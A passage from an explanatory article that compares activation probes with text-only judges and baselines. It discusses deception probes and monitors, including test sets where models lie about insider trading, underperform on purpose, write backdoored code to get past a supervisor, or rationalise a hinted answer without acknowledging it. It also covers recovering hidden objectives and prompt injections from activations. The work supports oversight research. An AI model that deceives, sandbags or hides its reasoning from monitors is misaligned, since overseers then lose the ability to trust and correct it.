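The ranking also depends on the metric, so a researcher who picks the metric after seeing the results can choose which classifier ranks first. With false alarms held to 10%, the entropy classifier missed 64% of the sensitive families and the probe missed 71%. But the probe had the better Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (0.204 against 0.214, where lower is better).

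### Trained classifiers and untrained judges

The judge in the table was also at a disadvantage because the probe had trained on 134 labelled families, while the judge had only its instructions. Training teaches a classifier how to read a signal, but also where the researchers drew the line between the classes, how common each class is, and which features happen to accompany it. Unequal access to labels is the most common unfairness in measurements of the gap. Researchers can reduce it by putting labelled examples in the judge's prompt, fine-tuning the judge on the labels, or using a stronger judge. None of these can raise the judge's performance above the text-only ceiling, so they matter most when the text contains evidence.

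Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026), in *Opening LLM Judges*, tested several ways to improve how well open models judge which of two answers people preferred, including probes on the judges' own activations. In a comparison that allowed every method the same 256 human labels, the judges' plain verdicts had a mean accuracy of 56.8%. Averaging over both orders of the answers raised it to 60.0%, and a prompt telling the judge to ignore length and position raised it to 61.7%. The probe reached 68.2%. But such a prompt hardly uses the labels, so these figures still compare a probe that learned from the labels with judges that mostly didn't.

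Fine-tuning the judge on labels with LoRA, a low-compute method that trains small additions to a model's weights, raised its accuracy from 55.0% to 72.4%. The probe reached 63.4% with the same number of labels, about 8 points above the judge before fine-tuning and 9 points below it afterward.

Fine-tuning can also lower a judge's accuracy. When Mukherjee and Sitaram retrained all the weights of a 24-billion-parameter judge on 3,349 labels, its accuracy fell from 70.0% to 65.9%, while the probe reached 75.3%. They used a standard recipe without adjusting it, and say a better-tuned judge might avoid the drop. In an exact McNemar test on 590 shared cases, the probe was ahead of the original judge by 4.9 points, with an interval from 1.7 to 8.3. They couldn't run the test against the fine-tuned judge because they hadn't kept its answers to individual cases.

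### Text-only baselines

A text-only baseline is a classifier trained on the text with the same labels and splits as the probe, so the probe has no advantage from training when the two are compared. The usual choice is TF-IDF with logistic regression. TF-IDF turns a text into a list with one number for each word, and often one for each pair of neighbouring words. The number is high if the word or pair is frequent in that text and rare in the others.

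A simple classifier using TF-IDF features can score nearly as well as a probe. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) reports AUROCs for detecting responses that tell users what they want to hear. On responses from Gemma-3-12B, TF-IDF scored 0.97 for factual questions and 0.91 for matters of opinion, within 0.01 to 0.03 of the probe. On responses from Llama-3.1-8B, it scored 0.88 and 0.84, and the probe scored 0.03 to 0.08 higher. The paper interprets the difference on Llama as a sign that the activations contain something that can't be recovered from the text. I don't think the comparison supports this, since TF-IDF ignores almost all word order and a better text classifier might match the probe.

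The baseline also needs enough labels. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) trained TF-IDF classifiers to detect toxic text, and the AUROC rose from 0.836 with 500 labels to 0.904 with the full set of about 5,082. A probe may need fewer labels than a classifier that starts from raw words, because it starts from activations in which the model has already processed the text. With a small training set, a probe's lead over TF-IDF may therefore be due only to TF-IDF needing more labels.

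Text embeddings help the baseline in a similar way. An embedding model turns the text into a vector, and the researcher trains the same kind of classifier on that vector. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), a study of whether activations predict later events in a story, used embeddings of 3,072 numbers to bring them closer in size to the activations. It claims an advantage for the activations only where the probe beats two kinds of embedding after a correction for multiple tests. Even then, it notes that the advantage is over those particular embeddings and that the text may still contain the information. Fine-tuning a whole language model to classify the text gives an even stronger baseline but takes more compute.

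The baseline should read everything the model had read when the researchers recorded its activations. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* cuts the text at the exact character where the activations were recorded. In *Why2Speak*, the baseline reads only the prompt. Probes on activations from before the chain of thought were only modestly better than this baseline, while probes on activations from after it were much better. This shows that something relevant appears during the reasoning. But the later activations depend on every word of the reasoning, and a classifier that read those words might have improved as much.

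### Control tasks

A probe can still score well on unseen cases by memorising. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) devised a way to measure how much a probe can memorise. They trained probes to recover parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they randomly assigned each word in the vocabulary one of 45 tags and used that tag wherever the word occurred, so "dog" might be tagged as a preposition throughout. Because these tags don't follow grammar, a probe can predict them only by recognising the word and remembering its tag. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

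| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes are nearly equal in accuracy on the real task. But the large network could learn almost any assignment of tags to words, so its 97.3% accuracy is weaker evidence that ELMo represents grammar. Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0).

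The same idea applies to detectors of how a text was produced. A researcher can give each question a random label, keep that label for every answer to the question, and train the detector as usual. If the detector scores well above chance on new answers to the same questions, it is recognising questions, and its score on the real labels may partly come from that too. If the test set contains only questions that were not in the training set, the detector cannot predict the random labels, and recognising questions no longer raises its score. Mukherjee and Sitaram instead shuffled the labels separately for every case. This leaves nothing to learn or memorise, so a score clearly above chance would point to an error in the procedure. Their shuffled probes scored 50.7%.

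Pimentel and colleagues object that control tasks look nothing like language. The word "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text, but in a control task it always has the same tag. The best model for the task therefore memorises each word's tag and guesses the most frequent tag for new words. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a case where selectivity was misleading. A probe built from prompts scored 74.5% on random tags, only 19.8 points below its score on real ones. This made it the least selective probe in the study, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. Selectivity is based on the assumption that success on random tags comes from the probe alone, but the activations contribute too, because they make the word easy to recognise.

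### What activations add to a baseline

Subtracting a text baseline's score from a probe's score can also mislead, as Hewitt and colleagues pointed out when they proposed conditional probing. Suppose the wording of a text reveals the label in half of the cases and the activations reveal it in the other half. A text classifier and a probe each get their half right and guess on the rest, so both score 75%. The difference of zero suggests that the activations are useless, but a classifier that reads both the text and the activations gets every case right.

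Conditional probing, which compares classifiers trained with and without the activations, measures this contribution. With $B$ for the baseline features and $H$ for the activations, it is

$$\text{Score}([B; H]) - \text{Score}([B; 0]),$$

where the brackets join two lists of numbers into one, and the zeros stand in for the missing activations. In the example the result is 100% minus 75%, or 25 points. If the score is the negative log loss, the difference estimates $L_{\mathcal V}(Z \mid B) - L_{\mathcal V}(Z \mid B, H)$, which is the usable information about the label that the activations add for a reader who already has the baseline.

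Hewitt and colleagues applied this to ELMo, using each word's embedding, which ignores the rest of the sentence, as the baseline. Simple subtraction showed that the first layer had 0.20 bits more usable information about parts of speech than the baseline and the second layer had 0.16 bits more. Conditional probing showed that the layers added 0.22 and 0.20 bits. So the second layer had lost some of what the word alone reveals but kept most of what comes from context.

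In a similar test in the physics experiment, Mishra, Sharma and Kumar combined nine measurements that need no activations, including entropy and prompt length, into one classifier with an AUROC of 0.705. Adding the activations raised the AUROC to 0.772. The interval for the gain runs from −0.001 to 0.137, so the activations probably add something, but 135 families are too few to be sure. A baseline with more measurements could also shrink the gain.

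### Tests of the instruments

Some tools for reading activations produce sentences instead of scores. An activation verbalizer is a language model that receives another model's activations and answers questions about them. In *Do Natural Language Descriptions of Model Activations Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) tested two methods on a benchmark used in earlier work. For example, the target model reads a text about the United States, and the verbalizer has to name the country's currency from the activations. As a baseline, they gave the same kind of language model the text and the question without any activations.

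| Average accuracy | Llama 3.1-8B | Ministral-8B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LIT, fine-tuned to read a whole layer | 64% | 61% |
| Patchscopes, reads one token's vector without training | 38% | 27% |
| Text and question only | 64% | 68% |

A decoder with no access to activations did at least as well as the verbalizers. The benchmark therefore can't show that a verbalizer's output contains anything beyond the input text and the verbalizer's own general knowledge.

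Li and colleagues then built a test that could not be solved with general knowledge. They invented people with made-up attributes, such as a favourite food, and trained the target model on their biographies, so that the facts were in its weights but not in the question. Both verbalizers scored zero, even in a larger version where LIT's verbalizer had also been trained on the biographies. A linear probe on the target's activations averaged 25%, compared with 10% for guessing, so the activations contained some of the information that the verbalizers failed to report.

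A researcher can test the judge itself by planting a signal in the text. Sood did this with a newer kind of verbalizer, the natural language autoencoder, in *Natural Language Autoencoders can verbalize influence but don't report whether it changed the outcome*. In this autoencoder, one model describes an activation vector in words, and another tries to rebuild the vector from the description. Training rewards an accurate rebuild. Sood asked models survey questions with and without pressure towards one option, and called a run swayed if the pressure moved the answer to that option. Sood planned to have a language model judge whether the descriptions revealed that a run had been swayed.

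Before relying on the judge, Sood showed it pairs of descriptions, one from a swayed run and one from an unswayed run with the same answer, and asked which was which. Every swayed description contained a planted word that never occurred in the others, so checking for that word would have given a score of 100%. Guessing would have given 50%. The judge scored 43.0% on descriptions from the Qwen autoencoder and 70.5% on those from the Gemma autoencoder. It did well when a description included a sentence explicitly stating the influence, so it could follow the instructions.

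Sood concluded that the judge had missed the word, and stopped using the judge. But a judge that noticed the strange word would still have had to guess which kind of run it marked, because nothing in a single pair reveals that. A word-count classifier learns it immediately from the labels. The judge's failure may therefore reflect a lack of training as much as poor reading, and a rerun with a few labelled pairs in the prompt could separate the two. Either way, a judge's failure to find anything is weak evidence that the text contains nothing to find.

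For the main comparison, Sood used trained classifiers and kept all runs about the same question on one side of the split. When the pressure was a claim that most people had chosen some option, a word-count classifier on the Qwen descriptions had an AUROC of 0.577. The model's answer alone gave 0.579, so the descriptions added nothing. A probe on the same activations reached 0.859.

### The black-to-white boost

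A company that can run a probe can also read the text, so it will want to know whether the probe improves a monitor it already has. Parrack, Attubato and Heimersheim (2025) measure this in *Benchmarking Deception Probes via Black-to-White Performance Boosts*. A black-box monitor is a language model that reads the transcript. A white-box monitor is the same model given the same transcript plus the probe's score for each token. The black-to-white boost is the white-box monitor's performance minus the black-box monitor's.

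The boost can differ a lot from the detection gap. In the example with 100 texts, the classifier beats the judge by 12 points. A monitor that always picked the correct verdict when the two disagreed would be right on 83 texts, a boost of 20 points over the judge. A monitor that followed the classifier on texts where only the judge was right could do worse than the judge alone. A classifier that scores below the judge can still give a boost if it catches cases that the judge misses.

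Parrack and colleagues took deception probes that the safety organisation Apollo Research had already trained, and used Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the monitor. They tested on five datasets:

- role-play scenarios that give the model a reason to lie
- deceptive claims diluted with many honest ones
- a trading assistant that trades on inside information and then lies about it or confesses
- a model instructed to underperform on questions about dangerous knowledge
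- code, safe or backdoored, that the model has to get past a supervisor.

The comparison covered eight methods: the two monitors, an ensemble of the text monitor and the probe, and five ways of turning token scores into a single number, such as averaging them, taking the maximum, or asking the model "Are you deceptive?" and running the probe on its answer, "No".

The white-box monitor generally did better than the black-box one, except on the backdoored code, where monitoring without the probe scores worked better. The researchers call the boosts "weak but encouraging". Without any monitor, the best probe's score, averaged over the whole response, had a mean AUROC of 0.94 across the five datasets, and it caught 97% of the deceptive responses at a threshold set for 1% false alarms on control data. A strong probe can still give a weak boost if the monitor already catches most of the same cases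 from the text, or if it makes poor use of the probe scores.

The scores were better at identifying deceptive responses than at locating the false statement within them, and probing a single token worked less well than averaging across tokens. This limits how much a monitor can gain from seeing a score next to each token. The boost was also measured with a particular pair of probe and monitor. The monitor, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, dates from 2024, and a more capable one might depend less on the scores or make better use of them.

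## Recovering hidden instructions and reasoning styles

A system prompt can tell a model how to reason as well as what to recommend, for example by asking itself questions or drawing analogies. The finished text may not show which method the prompt specified. *Transformers Have Computational Signatures Orthogonal to Semantic Content*, a 2026 LessWrong post by an author writing as luxia, reports that a classifier on a model's activations recognised one reasoning style 65% of the time, while a much stronger model that read the text recognised it 28% of the time. The study was small, unreviewed and limited to a single model, so its numbers need checking before anyone relies on them.

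### Three runs on a small model

luxia used Llama 3.2 3B, an open model from Meta with 3 billion parameters. A system prompt told the model to reason in one of five styles about a simple topic, such as why the sky is blue. While the model wrote, luxia recorded four groups of features, which the post calls tiers:

- statistics of the logits, such as their entropy
- attention patterns, which show where in the context each head took its information from
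- changes in the KV cache as the answer grew
- the residual stream, reduced to the few directions along which the vectors vary most.

A random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees, then predicted the style from these features. The judge, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, read only the unlabelled texts. With five styles, random guessing would be correct 20% of the time.

In the first run the styles were analytical, creative, uncertain, confident and emotional. The classifier's accuracy was 76% and the judge's was 60%. The judge recognised every analytical and creative text but only 33% of the confident ones and 7% of the uncertain ones, and it labelled most texts in both of those styles analytical. The classifier told confident from uncertain texts 76.7% of the time, against 50% by chance, almost entirely from the entropy of the logits and the probability of the top token.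 So on these styles, someone who could see the model's output probabilities would have done about as well as someone with all four groups of features.

luxia suspected that prompts of this kind only suggested a mood, and that a small model might not work any differently in response. The second run therefore prescribed procedures: structured, associative, deliberative, compressed and pedagogical. The classifier rose to 93% and the judge to 91%, mostly because each style came with its own layout. Deliberative texts were an exception, with 87% for the classifier and 60% for the judge, which luxia thinks went by the headings. On pedagogical texts the judge was ahead, by 100% to 80%.

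For the third run, luxia told the model to write flowing paragraphs in every style: linear, analogical, Socratic (reasoning through questions), contrastive and dialectical. The classifier's accuracy fell to about 70%. A new text-only baseline, which classified texts by TF-IDF word counts, reached 68%. On Socratic texts, the classifier scored 65%, the baseline 45% and the judge 28%. The judge labelled 12 of the 18 Socratic texts as linear. On contrastive texts, the baseline scored 95% and the classifier 60%, because expressions like "however" revealed the style.

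The average gap between classifier and judge shrank from 16 points to 2 when the layout revealed the style. Once the layout was uniform, a gap of 37 points appeared on one style. luxia gives no average for the judge in the third run, so we can't tell whether the average gap widened.

The most useful features also changed between runs. Logit statistics were the best single group in the first run (57%, against 48% for attention and 41% for the KV cache). In the third run, the KV cache features alone reached 64% and the logits were near chance. luxia takes this to mean that the signal moves deeper into the model as surface cues disappear. But the styles changed along with the formatting, which could also explain the shift.

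In a separate test, luxia varied only the sampling temperature, using 0.3 and 0.9. Logit statistics distinguished the two temperatures 90% of the time, while the KV cache features fell to chance. This fits the temperature example above and is decent evidence that the two groups of features capture different information. luxia calls them independent systems, which seems too strong because the model uses the KV cache to compute its logits.

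### What 18 texts per style can show

If there were 18 texts per style, the reported percentages correspond to roughly these counts and 95% intervals.

| Style | Detector | Reported | Nearest count | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Socratic | Classifier | 65% | 12 of 18 | 44–84% |
| Socratic | Word counts | 45% | 8 of 18 | 25–66% |
| Socratic | Judge | 28% | 5 of 18 | 12–51% |
| Contrastive | Classifier | 60% | 11 of 18 | 39–80% |
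| Contrastive | Word counts | 95% | 17 of 18 | 74–99% |

McNemar's test would be more sensitive than comparing these intervals, but it requires knowing which texts each detector got right. The post doesn't report this, so we can only calculate the extremes. If the classifier recognised all five Socratic texts that the judge recognised, the two disagreed on seven texts and the classifier was right on all of them. The chance of a split that uneven between equally good detectors is 1.6%. If the classifier missed all five, the disagreements split 12 to 5 in its favour, and the chance is 14%.

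The Socratic gap was also the largest of five, and luxia singled it out after seeing the results. A simple correction for this is to multiply the probabilities by five, which gives a range from 8% to 72%. The gap may well be real, but 18 texts are too few to establish it.

The evidence that the classifier beats word counts on Socratic texts is weaker still. Its lead is four texts, and even if it won every disagreement, a four-to-zero split would happen by chance 12.5% of the time. The evidence that word counts do better on contrastive texts is stronger, since their lead there would happen by chance between 3% and 7% of the time. Over all 90 texts, the difference between 70% and 68% is about two texts.

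(The figures for the classifier and for word counts are all multiples of 5%, which would fit 20 texts per style better than 18. The judge may then have labelled slightly fewer texts than the classifier. The conclusions are the same with 20.)

The classifier was right on 70% of 90 texts, with a confidence interval of roughly 60% to 78%, far above the 20% expected from guessing. It is not known how much of that accuracy a good reader could have matched from the text alone.

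### The comparison on new topics

luxia was also bothered by the near tie with word counts and ran a further comparison. A small neural network learned to place texts of the same style close together and texts of different styles far apart, and luxia then classified each test text by its nearest neighbours. All the test texts were about topics that the network had not trained on. With the internal features as input, accuracy was 78%. With sentence embeddings it was 48%, and with word counts 14%.

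I don't think we can learn much about the text from the 14%. Word counts had reached 68% with the earlier method, which according to luxia was also tested on new topics. If so, the change of method must explain the drop. The network fitted its training texts perfectly and then scored no better than guessing, as often happens when a flexible model gets many word features and fewer than a hundred texts. The fairest comparison is probably between the best result for each kind of input, 78% and 68%. The 10-point difference has an interval from about −3 to 23, treating the two results as independent. The 78% may also be a little high, because luxia seems to have used only the 366 attention and KV cache features after finding on the same texts that the other features lowered accuracy.

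The post gives two more results as evidence that the internal features are independent of the text. In one, luxia used regression to predict each internal feature from the text, and the median $R^2$ was −1.11, meaning the squared error was about 2.1 times that of always guessing the feature's average. If text and features were unrelated, a well-tuned regression would score near zero. A score far below zero mainly shows that the regression overfitted.

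In the other, luxia added the sentence embeddings to the internal features, which corrected five classifications and made four others wrong. The embeddings added nothing overall, but that would also happen if the internal features already contained all their information, which is the opposite of independence. Conditional probing, with the text features as the baseline, would be a better test.

A footnote in the post reports a more direct measurement. luxia measured the distance between every pair of texts in internal features and in meaning, and found a correlation of 0.40 between the two distances. It would be near zero if they were unrelated. luxia acknowledges that topic explains more of the variation in the raw features than style does, and claims independence only for what remains after the network removes topic, though the post's title makes a stronger claim.

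### The prompt-swap test

The KV cache includes the system prompt, so a classifier on KV cache features might simply detect the stored instruction. Leaving out the prompt's own entries would not fully solve this, because later entries depend on the prompt too. *KV-Repurpose* (2026), a paper on reusing caches between requests, put a family name in front of a passage and kept only the passage's cache entries. When a model later answered questions using those entries, the name occasionally turned up in the answer.

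luxia tested for this by giving the model a Socratic system prompt followed by a user message that told it to write linearly. The model complied. The classifier could not tell these texts from ordinary linear ones, scoring 50% where guessing also gets 50%. If it had been detecting the stored system prompt, it should have done better. luxia concludes that the classifier tracks the reasoning the model actually carried out.

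The test is evidence against the simplest worry, that any Socratic system prompt in the cache sets off the classifier. It doesn't establish luxia's conclusion, though, because the swapped texts also read as linear. A classifier that relied entirely on traces of the text would have given the same result. The user's request for linear writing was also in the cache, so a classifier that detected the most recent instruction would have passed too. The precision of the 50% figure also depends on the number of texts. With 18 of each kind, the interval would run from about 34% to 66%.

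Testing whether the classifier detects something beyond the text requires texts that read alike but came from different instructions. The Socratic texts that the judge mistook for linear ones are candidates. A researcher could feed them and the linear texts back to the model without the system prompt, then retrain the classifier on the new activations. If the classifier still distinguished the two groups, the evidence would be in the text. If it failed, the original classifier had probably relied on the prompt's effect on the activations. Even a failure would not show that the model reasoned in questions, because the labels record what the prompt asked for, and a small model may partly ignore the prompt.

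luxia has one result that suggests the classifier learned more than the wording of particular prompts. Networks trained on one run partly carried over to another, with pedagogical texts matching Socratic ones about 76% of the time and dialectical texts matching deliberative ones 85% of the time. The prompts in the two runs were different. But texts in these styles may also resemble each other on the page, and the post doesn't report the same test for word counts.

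### The objection in the comments, and the search for replications

A commenter on the post objected that luxia seemed only to have given a model two kinds of prompt and trained a classifier on its internals to tell them apart. The commenter wrote that this could hardly reveal anything independent of meaning, and that the post gave too little detail for readers to tell whether luxia had done something else.

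luxia replied that every topic appeared in all five styles, that the formatting was the same throughout, and that the classifier always faced new topics. The reply cites the prompt swap as evidence that the signal doesn't come from the prompt, and the low scores of the judge (28%) and word counts (45%) as evidence that it doesn't come from the text. These answers deal with topic and layout. But both of the low scores are for Socratic texts alone, and over all five styles word counts were level with the classifier. The reply also says that text embeddings fail at the task, although 48% is well above chance. I think the objection mostly stands.

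luxia planned to repeat the experiment on a model with 8 billion parameters, but no replication seems to have appeared by October 2026. The closest independent work is a preprint by Edrington, Lyra and Watson (Lyra is listed as an AI), which covers 16 models and more than 5,600 trials. It reports that the geometry of the KV cache differs between kinds of processing, such as analytical and affective, and that it separates states such as deception and sycophancy within a model with AUROCs of 0.93 to 0.995. The researchers corrected for the number of tokens, which rules out length as an explanation but not wording. The preprint uses different features and labels from luxia's, so it lends some support to the general idea without replicating the result.

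*RADAR* (2025) uses attention and hidden states to distinguish recall from reasoning with 93% accuracy. Questions that call for recall usually read differently from questions that call for reasoning, so this figure should be compared with the accuracy of a classifier trained only on the text.

Kerce (2026), in *Engineering Verifiable Modularity in Transformers via Per-Layer Supervision*, built features that describe how a small model reaches a prediction, such as the layer at which the prediction settles. Clusters of raw activations mostly followed word type, with punctuation in one cluster and verbs in another. Clusters of the new features matched these barely better than chance (an agreement of 0.008, where 0 is chance and 1 is identity). Such features therefore need not follow vocabulary, though a reader of the whole text might still have been able to predict them.

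### Lists of instructions from activations

A monitor that identifies the hidden instruction would be more useful than one that picks a style from a list of five. *PRISM* (Gressel, Pankajakshan et al., 2026) trains an interpreter, a kind of activation verbalizer, to write a bullet list of the instructions another model was given. For the shopping assistant, a good list would include both "keep the answer short" and "favour brand A".

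The target model, Qwen3.5-9B, writes a response to a prompt, and the researchers save the residual vectors from layer 16 at the last 128 tokens of the response, but none from the prompt. A learned linear map then turns each vector into an input the interpreter can take in place of a word. The interpreter is the same Qwen model fine-tuned with LoRA, so a company that already runs Qwen needs little extra memory for it.

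Training had two stages and used about 280,000 prompts. In the first, the interpreter learned to reproduce a list of instructions that Qwen had extracted from each prompt. In a check of 180 list items, a person found 176 correct. But this kind of training penalises a correct instruction for being worded differently, so the second stage used reinforcement learning. The interpreter wrote six lists for the same activations, a judge model scored them, and training made the better lists more likely. Apart from a penalty for lists that are much too long or too short, the score was

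$$r = \text{coverage} - 0.4 \times \text{hallucination}.$$

Coverage is the share of the true instructions that the list recovers, and hallucination is the share of list items with no basis in the prompt or response. Suppose a prompt has six instructions, and a list of five items recovers four of them and invents one. Coverage is 0.67, hallucination is 0.2, and the score is 0.59. Gressel and colleagues gave hallucination less weight because an auditor can see an invented item but not a missed instruction.

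The test set for PRISM contained 1,000 prompts of four kinds: ordinary requests, requests with many constraints, system prompts with a hidden objective, and documents containing an injected instruction. The last two kinds did not occur in training. For comparison, GPT-5.5, a much larger model from OpenAI, read each full response and listed the instructions it could infer. The table gives coverage.

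| | Ordinary | Constraints | Hidden objectives | Injections | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PRISM | 0.977 | 0.761 | 0.646 | 0.685 | 0.767 |
| GPT-5.5, text only | 0.919 | 0.444 | 0.461 | 0.536 | 0.590 |
| PRISM, prompt attention blocked | 0.930 | 0.481 | 0.328 | 0.412 | 0.538 |
| PRISM, user prompt removed | 0.834 | 0.322 | 0.227 | 0.387 | 0.443 |

PRISM scores 0.18 higher on average than the text-only reader. It recovers 76% of the covert or injected instructions, and GPT-5.5 recovers 55%. The gap in the paper's overall reward is much larger (0.754 against 0.361), but this is partly an artefact of the length penalty. On ordinary requests, GPT-5.5 covers almost everything and invents nothing, yet its reward is only 0.396, which implies that it lists three or four items too many.

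The comparison is also uneven because PRISM was trained on 280,000 examples showing what counts as an instruction and how finely to split a request, while GPT-5.5 had no such training. A fairer baseline would be the same Qwen model trained on the same lists, with the text of the response as input, but the paper doesn't include one.

The last two rows of the table nearly fill this gap. Gressel and colleagues kept the response fixed and recomputed its activations while preventing the response tokens from attending to the prompt. The new activations depend only on the response, so the text-only ceiling applies to them. Coverage dropped from 0.767 to 0.538, slightly below GPT-5.5's. It fell by half on hidden objectives but barely changed on ordinary requests, because the response usually makes an ordinary request obvious. One would expect this pattern if PRISM's advantage came largely from traces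 of the prompt in the activations.

It is harder to tell how much of the drop comes from lost information, because PRISM had never trained on activations like these. For the last row, Gressel and colleagues replaced only the user's message and left the system prompt in place. PRISM should have had at least as much information as when the whole prompt was blocked, yet it did worse. Some of the drop must therefore come from the unfamiliar input, and Gressel and colleagues treat both experiments as robustness tests.

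The result seems fairly robust in other respects. Four training runs with different random seeds gave nearly the same coverage. PRISM reached 0.772 on 24,953 examples from three public collections of prompt injections. It scored lower on other target models, with 0.709 for Gemma-2-9B and 0.617 for Ministral-3-8B. The judge that scored the tests had also supplied the rewards in training, but when GPT-5.5 rescored the same lists, coverage fell only to 0.735.

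PRISM can recover what the prompt asked for even when the model didn't obey, so an instruction it lists may have had no effect on the answer. Qwen refused all 1,500 harmful prompts from one benchmark, and PRISM still recovered 61.5% of the adversarial instructions from the activations of the refusals. Refusals often mention what they refuse, so some of these instructions may have been recoverable from the text alone, but the test included no text-only reader for comparison. An operator with the full log can simply read the prompt, which is easier and more reliable. PRISM would be more useful to someone who has the activations but not the prompt. It would also be more useful if a later version could identify the instructions that shaped the response, which Gressel and colleagues name as the next step.

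### Different paths to the same answer

Luxia's experiment and PRISM both take their labels from the prompt. Belay (2026), in *Towards Computational Provenance*, studied a case in which the prompt and the answer are both the same and only the computation differs. Belay built small models that receive four numbers from 0 to 15 and must compute

$$z_2 = (a+b+c) \bmod 16, \qquad z_3 = (5z_2 + d) \bmod 16, \qquad y = z_3 \bmod 8.$$

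The answer is $y$ alone, and the models can reach it only through $z_2$ and $z_3$. For the input $(1, 1, 2, 1)$, $z_2$ is 4, $z_3$ is 5 and the answer is 5. Changing $z_2$ to 12 inside the model changes $z_3$ to 13 but leaves the answer at 5, so no judge of the answer could distinguish the two runs.

Belay then deliberately made the difference detectable in text. A separate text generator wrote short reports on each run, choosing between interchangeable words such as "thus" and "therefore", and the value of $z_2$ made some of these words slightly more likely. A detector given the scheme identified the right value in all 128 pairs of runs in each of four evaluations. A developer can therefore plant evidence of an internal state in text, but these results give no reason to think that such evidence appears without being planted.

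Belay also trained three ordinary four-layer transformers on the answers alone, without requiring them to compute $z_2$. All three solved the task perfectly. Linear probes on one of them, at 20 combinations of layer and token, recovered $z_2$ with at most 23.80% accuracy. Guessing gets 6.25%, and Belay had required 70%. The probes recovered $z_2 \bmod 8$ with 45.54% accuracy, below the required 90%, and distinguished $z_2$ from $z_2 + 8$ with 50.39% accuracy, which is close to guessing.

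The near-chance result is expected. Adding 8 to $z_2$ never changes the answer, so keeping track of the difference would not help a model trained only on answers. The 23.80% is also about half of 45.54%, which would happen if the probe had partial information about $z_2 \bmod 8$ and picked at random between the two values of $z_2$ that fit. The low score on $z_2 \bmod 8$ is more surprising, because the answer does depend on it. The model may combine the four inputs in another order, or hold the value in a form that no linear probe can read. A more flexible classifier might score higher, but perhaps only by adding $a$, $b$ and $c$ itself.

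## Detecting influences that the written reasoning leaves out

Unlike the text-only reader in the PRISM experiment, which never saw the prompt, a monitor that reads a model's chain of thought usually sees the prompt, the reasoning and the answer. It can still miss an influence, because the reason the model writes down may not be why it chose its answer. Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, tested whether a probe catches such cases when a monitor does not. In what they call motivated reasoning, a hint in the prompt changes the model's answer, and the model then justifies the new answer in its chain of thought without acknowledging the hint.

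### The same question with and without a hint

For each multiple-choice question, Mirtaheri and Belkin recorded the model's answer without a hint. They then asked the question again once for each option, with a hint pointing to that option. They labeled each hinted response by comparing its answer with the one the model gave without a hint.

Suppose a model is asked which planet has the shortest day and, without a hint, answers A, Jupiter. The runs with hints might go as follows.

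| Hint points to | Answer with the hint | Label |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A, Jupiter | A | aligned |
| B, Saturn | B | motivated |
| C, Earth | A | resistant |
| D, Mars | B | none (an uncommon case) |

Resistant runs are easy to spot because the answer differs from the hint. Motivated and aligned runs both end in the hinted option. In the motivated run above, the model might write that Saturn is a gas giant, that gas giants spin fast and that a day on Saturn lasts less than 11 hours, all of which is true. If the model had also answered Saturn without the hint, the run would count as aligned, and it could contain the same sentences. Whether a run is motivated or aligned depends on what the model would have answered without the hint, which the transcript doesn't record.

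In one case, Qwen-3-8B answered a school science question with A when given no hint and with B when a hint favoured B. Its reasoning supported B without mentioning the hint. The monitor classified the answer as not motivated by the hint, but the probe gave the run a score of 0.954 for motivated reasoning, out of a maximum of 1.

The labels compare answers, so they only roughly indicate why the model chose an answer. In an aligned run, the model may also have relied on the hint but given the same answer it would have given without it. A model that was almost undecided might also switch answers after any small change to the prompt. Mirtaheri and Belkin always took the most likely token, which removes the randomness of sampling but not this instability.

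### Hints, models and questions

The hints came in three forms. A sycophancy hint is a claim that an expert favours the option. A consistency hint inserts an earlier reply in which the model appears to have chosen the option, and the user then asks it to explain its reasoning. A metadata hint puts the option in an XML tag named "correct-choice". Consistency hints produced the largest share of motivated runs and metadata hints the smallest.

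The models were Qwen-3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma-3-4B, all small and open. The questions came from MMLU (exam questions from many fields), ARC-Challenge (science), CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) and AQuA (algebra word problems). The models resisted hints most often on algebra and followed them more often on everyday knowledge, where it is easier to make a case for several options. Motivated runs were most common with Gemma, the smallest model.

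Mirtaheri and Belkin trained a separate probe for every combination of model, benchmark and hint type. They used 3,200 questions from each benchmark for training and 800 for testing, except for ARC-Challenge, where they used 800 and 200. They kept all versions of a question in the same set, either training or test.

To keep only runs where the model didn't acknowledge the hint, they dropped those whose reasoning contained the word "hint", "expert" or "metadata". A check with a language model suggested that this caught nearly all open mentions. They didn't filter the runs with consistency hints, so the reasoning in some of those may refer openly to the earlier answer. In those runs the user had also asked the model to explain that answer, so a model that argues for it is partly following that request.

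### Recursive Feature Machines

The probe is a Recursive Feature Machine (RFM), a method Belkin helped develop. It repeats three steps, and each round refines its estimate of which directions in the activations matter for predicting the label.

The first step measures how similar two residual vectors $x$ and $x'$ are:

$$K_M(x,x') = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{L}\sqrt{(x-x')^\top M\,(x-x')}\right).$$

The matrix $M$ sets how much each direction counts towards the distance, and $L$ sets how quickly similarity falls as the distance grows. Identical vectors score 1, and vectors far apart score close to 0.

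The second step fits a predictor by kernel ridge regression. Label the motivated training runs 1 and the aligned ones 0, and collect the labels in $y$. The prediction for a new vector is a weighted sum of its similarities to all the training vectors,

$$\hat f(x) = \sum_i \alpha_i K_M(x_i, x), \qquad \alpha = (K + \lambda I)^{-1} y,$$

where $K$ holds the similarities between training vectors and $\lambda$ discourages large weights. Roughly speaking, a new run gets a high score if its activations resemble those of motivated runs.

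The third step updates $M$. At each training vector, the gradient $\nabla \hat f(x_i)$ points in the direction in which the prediction rises fastest. The new matrix averages the products of these gradients with themselves:

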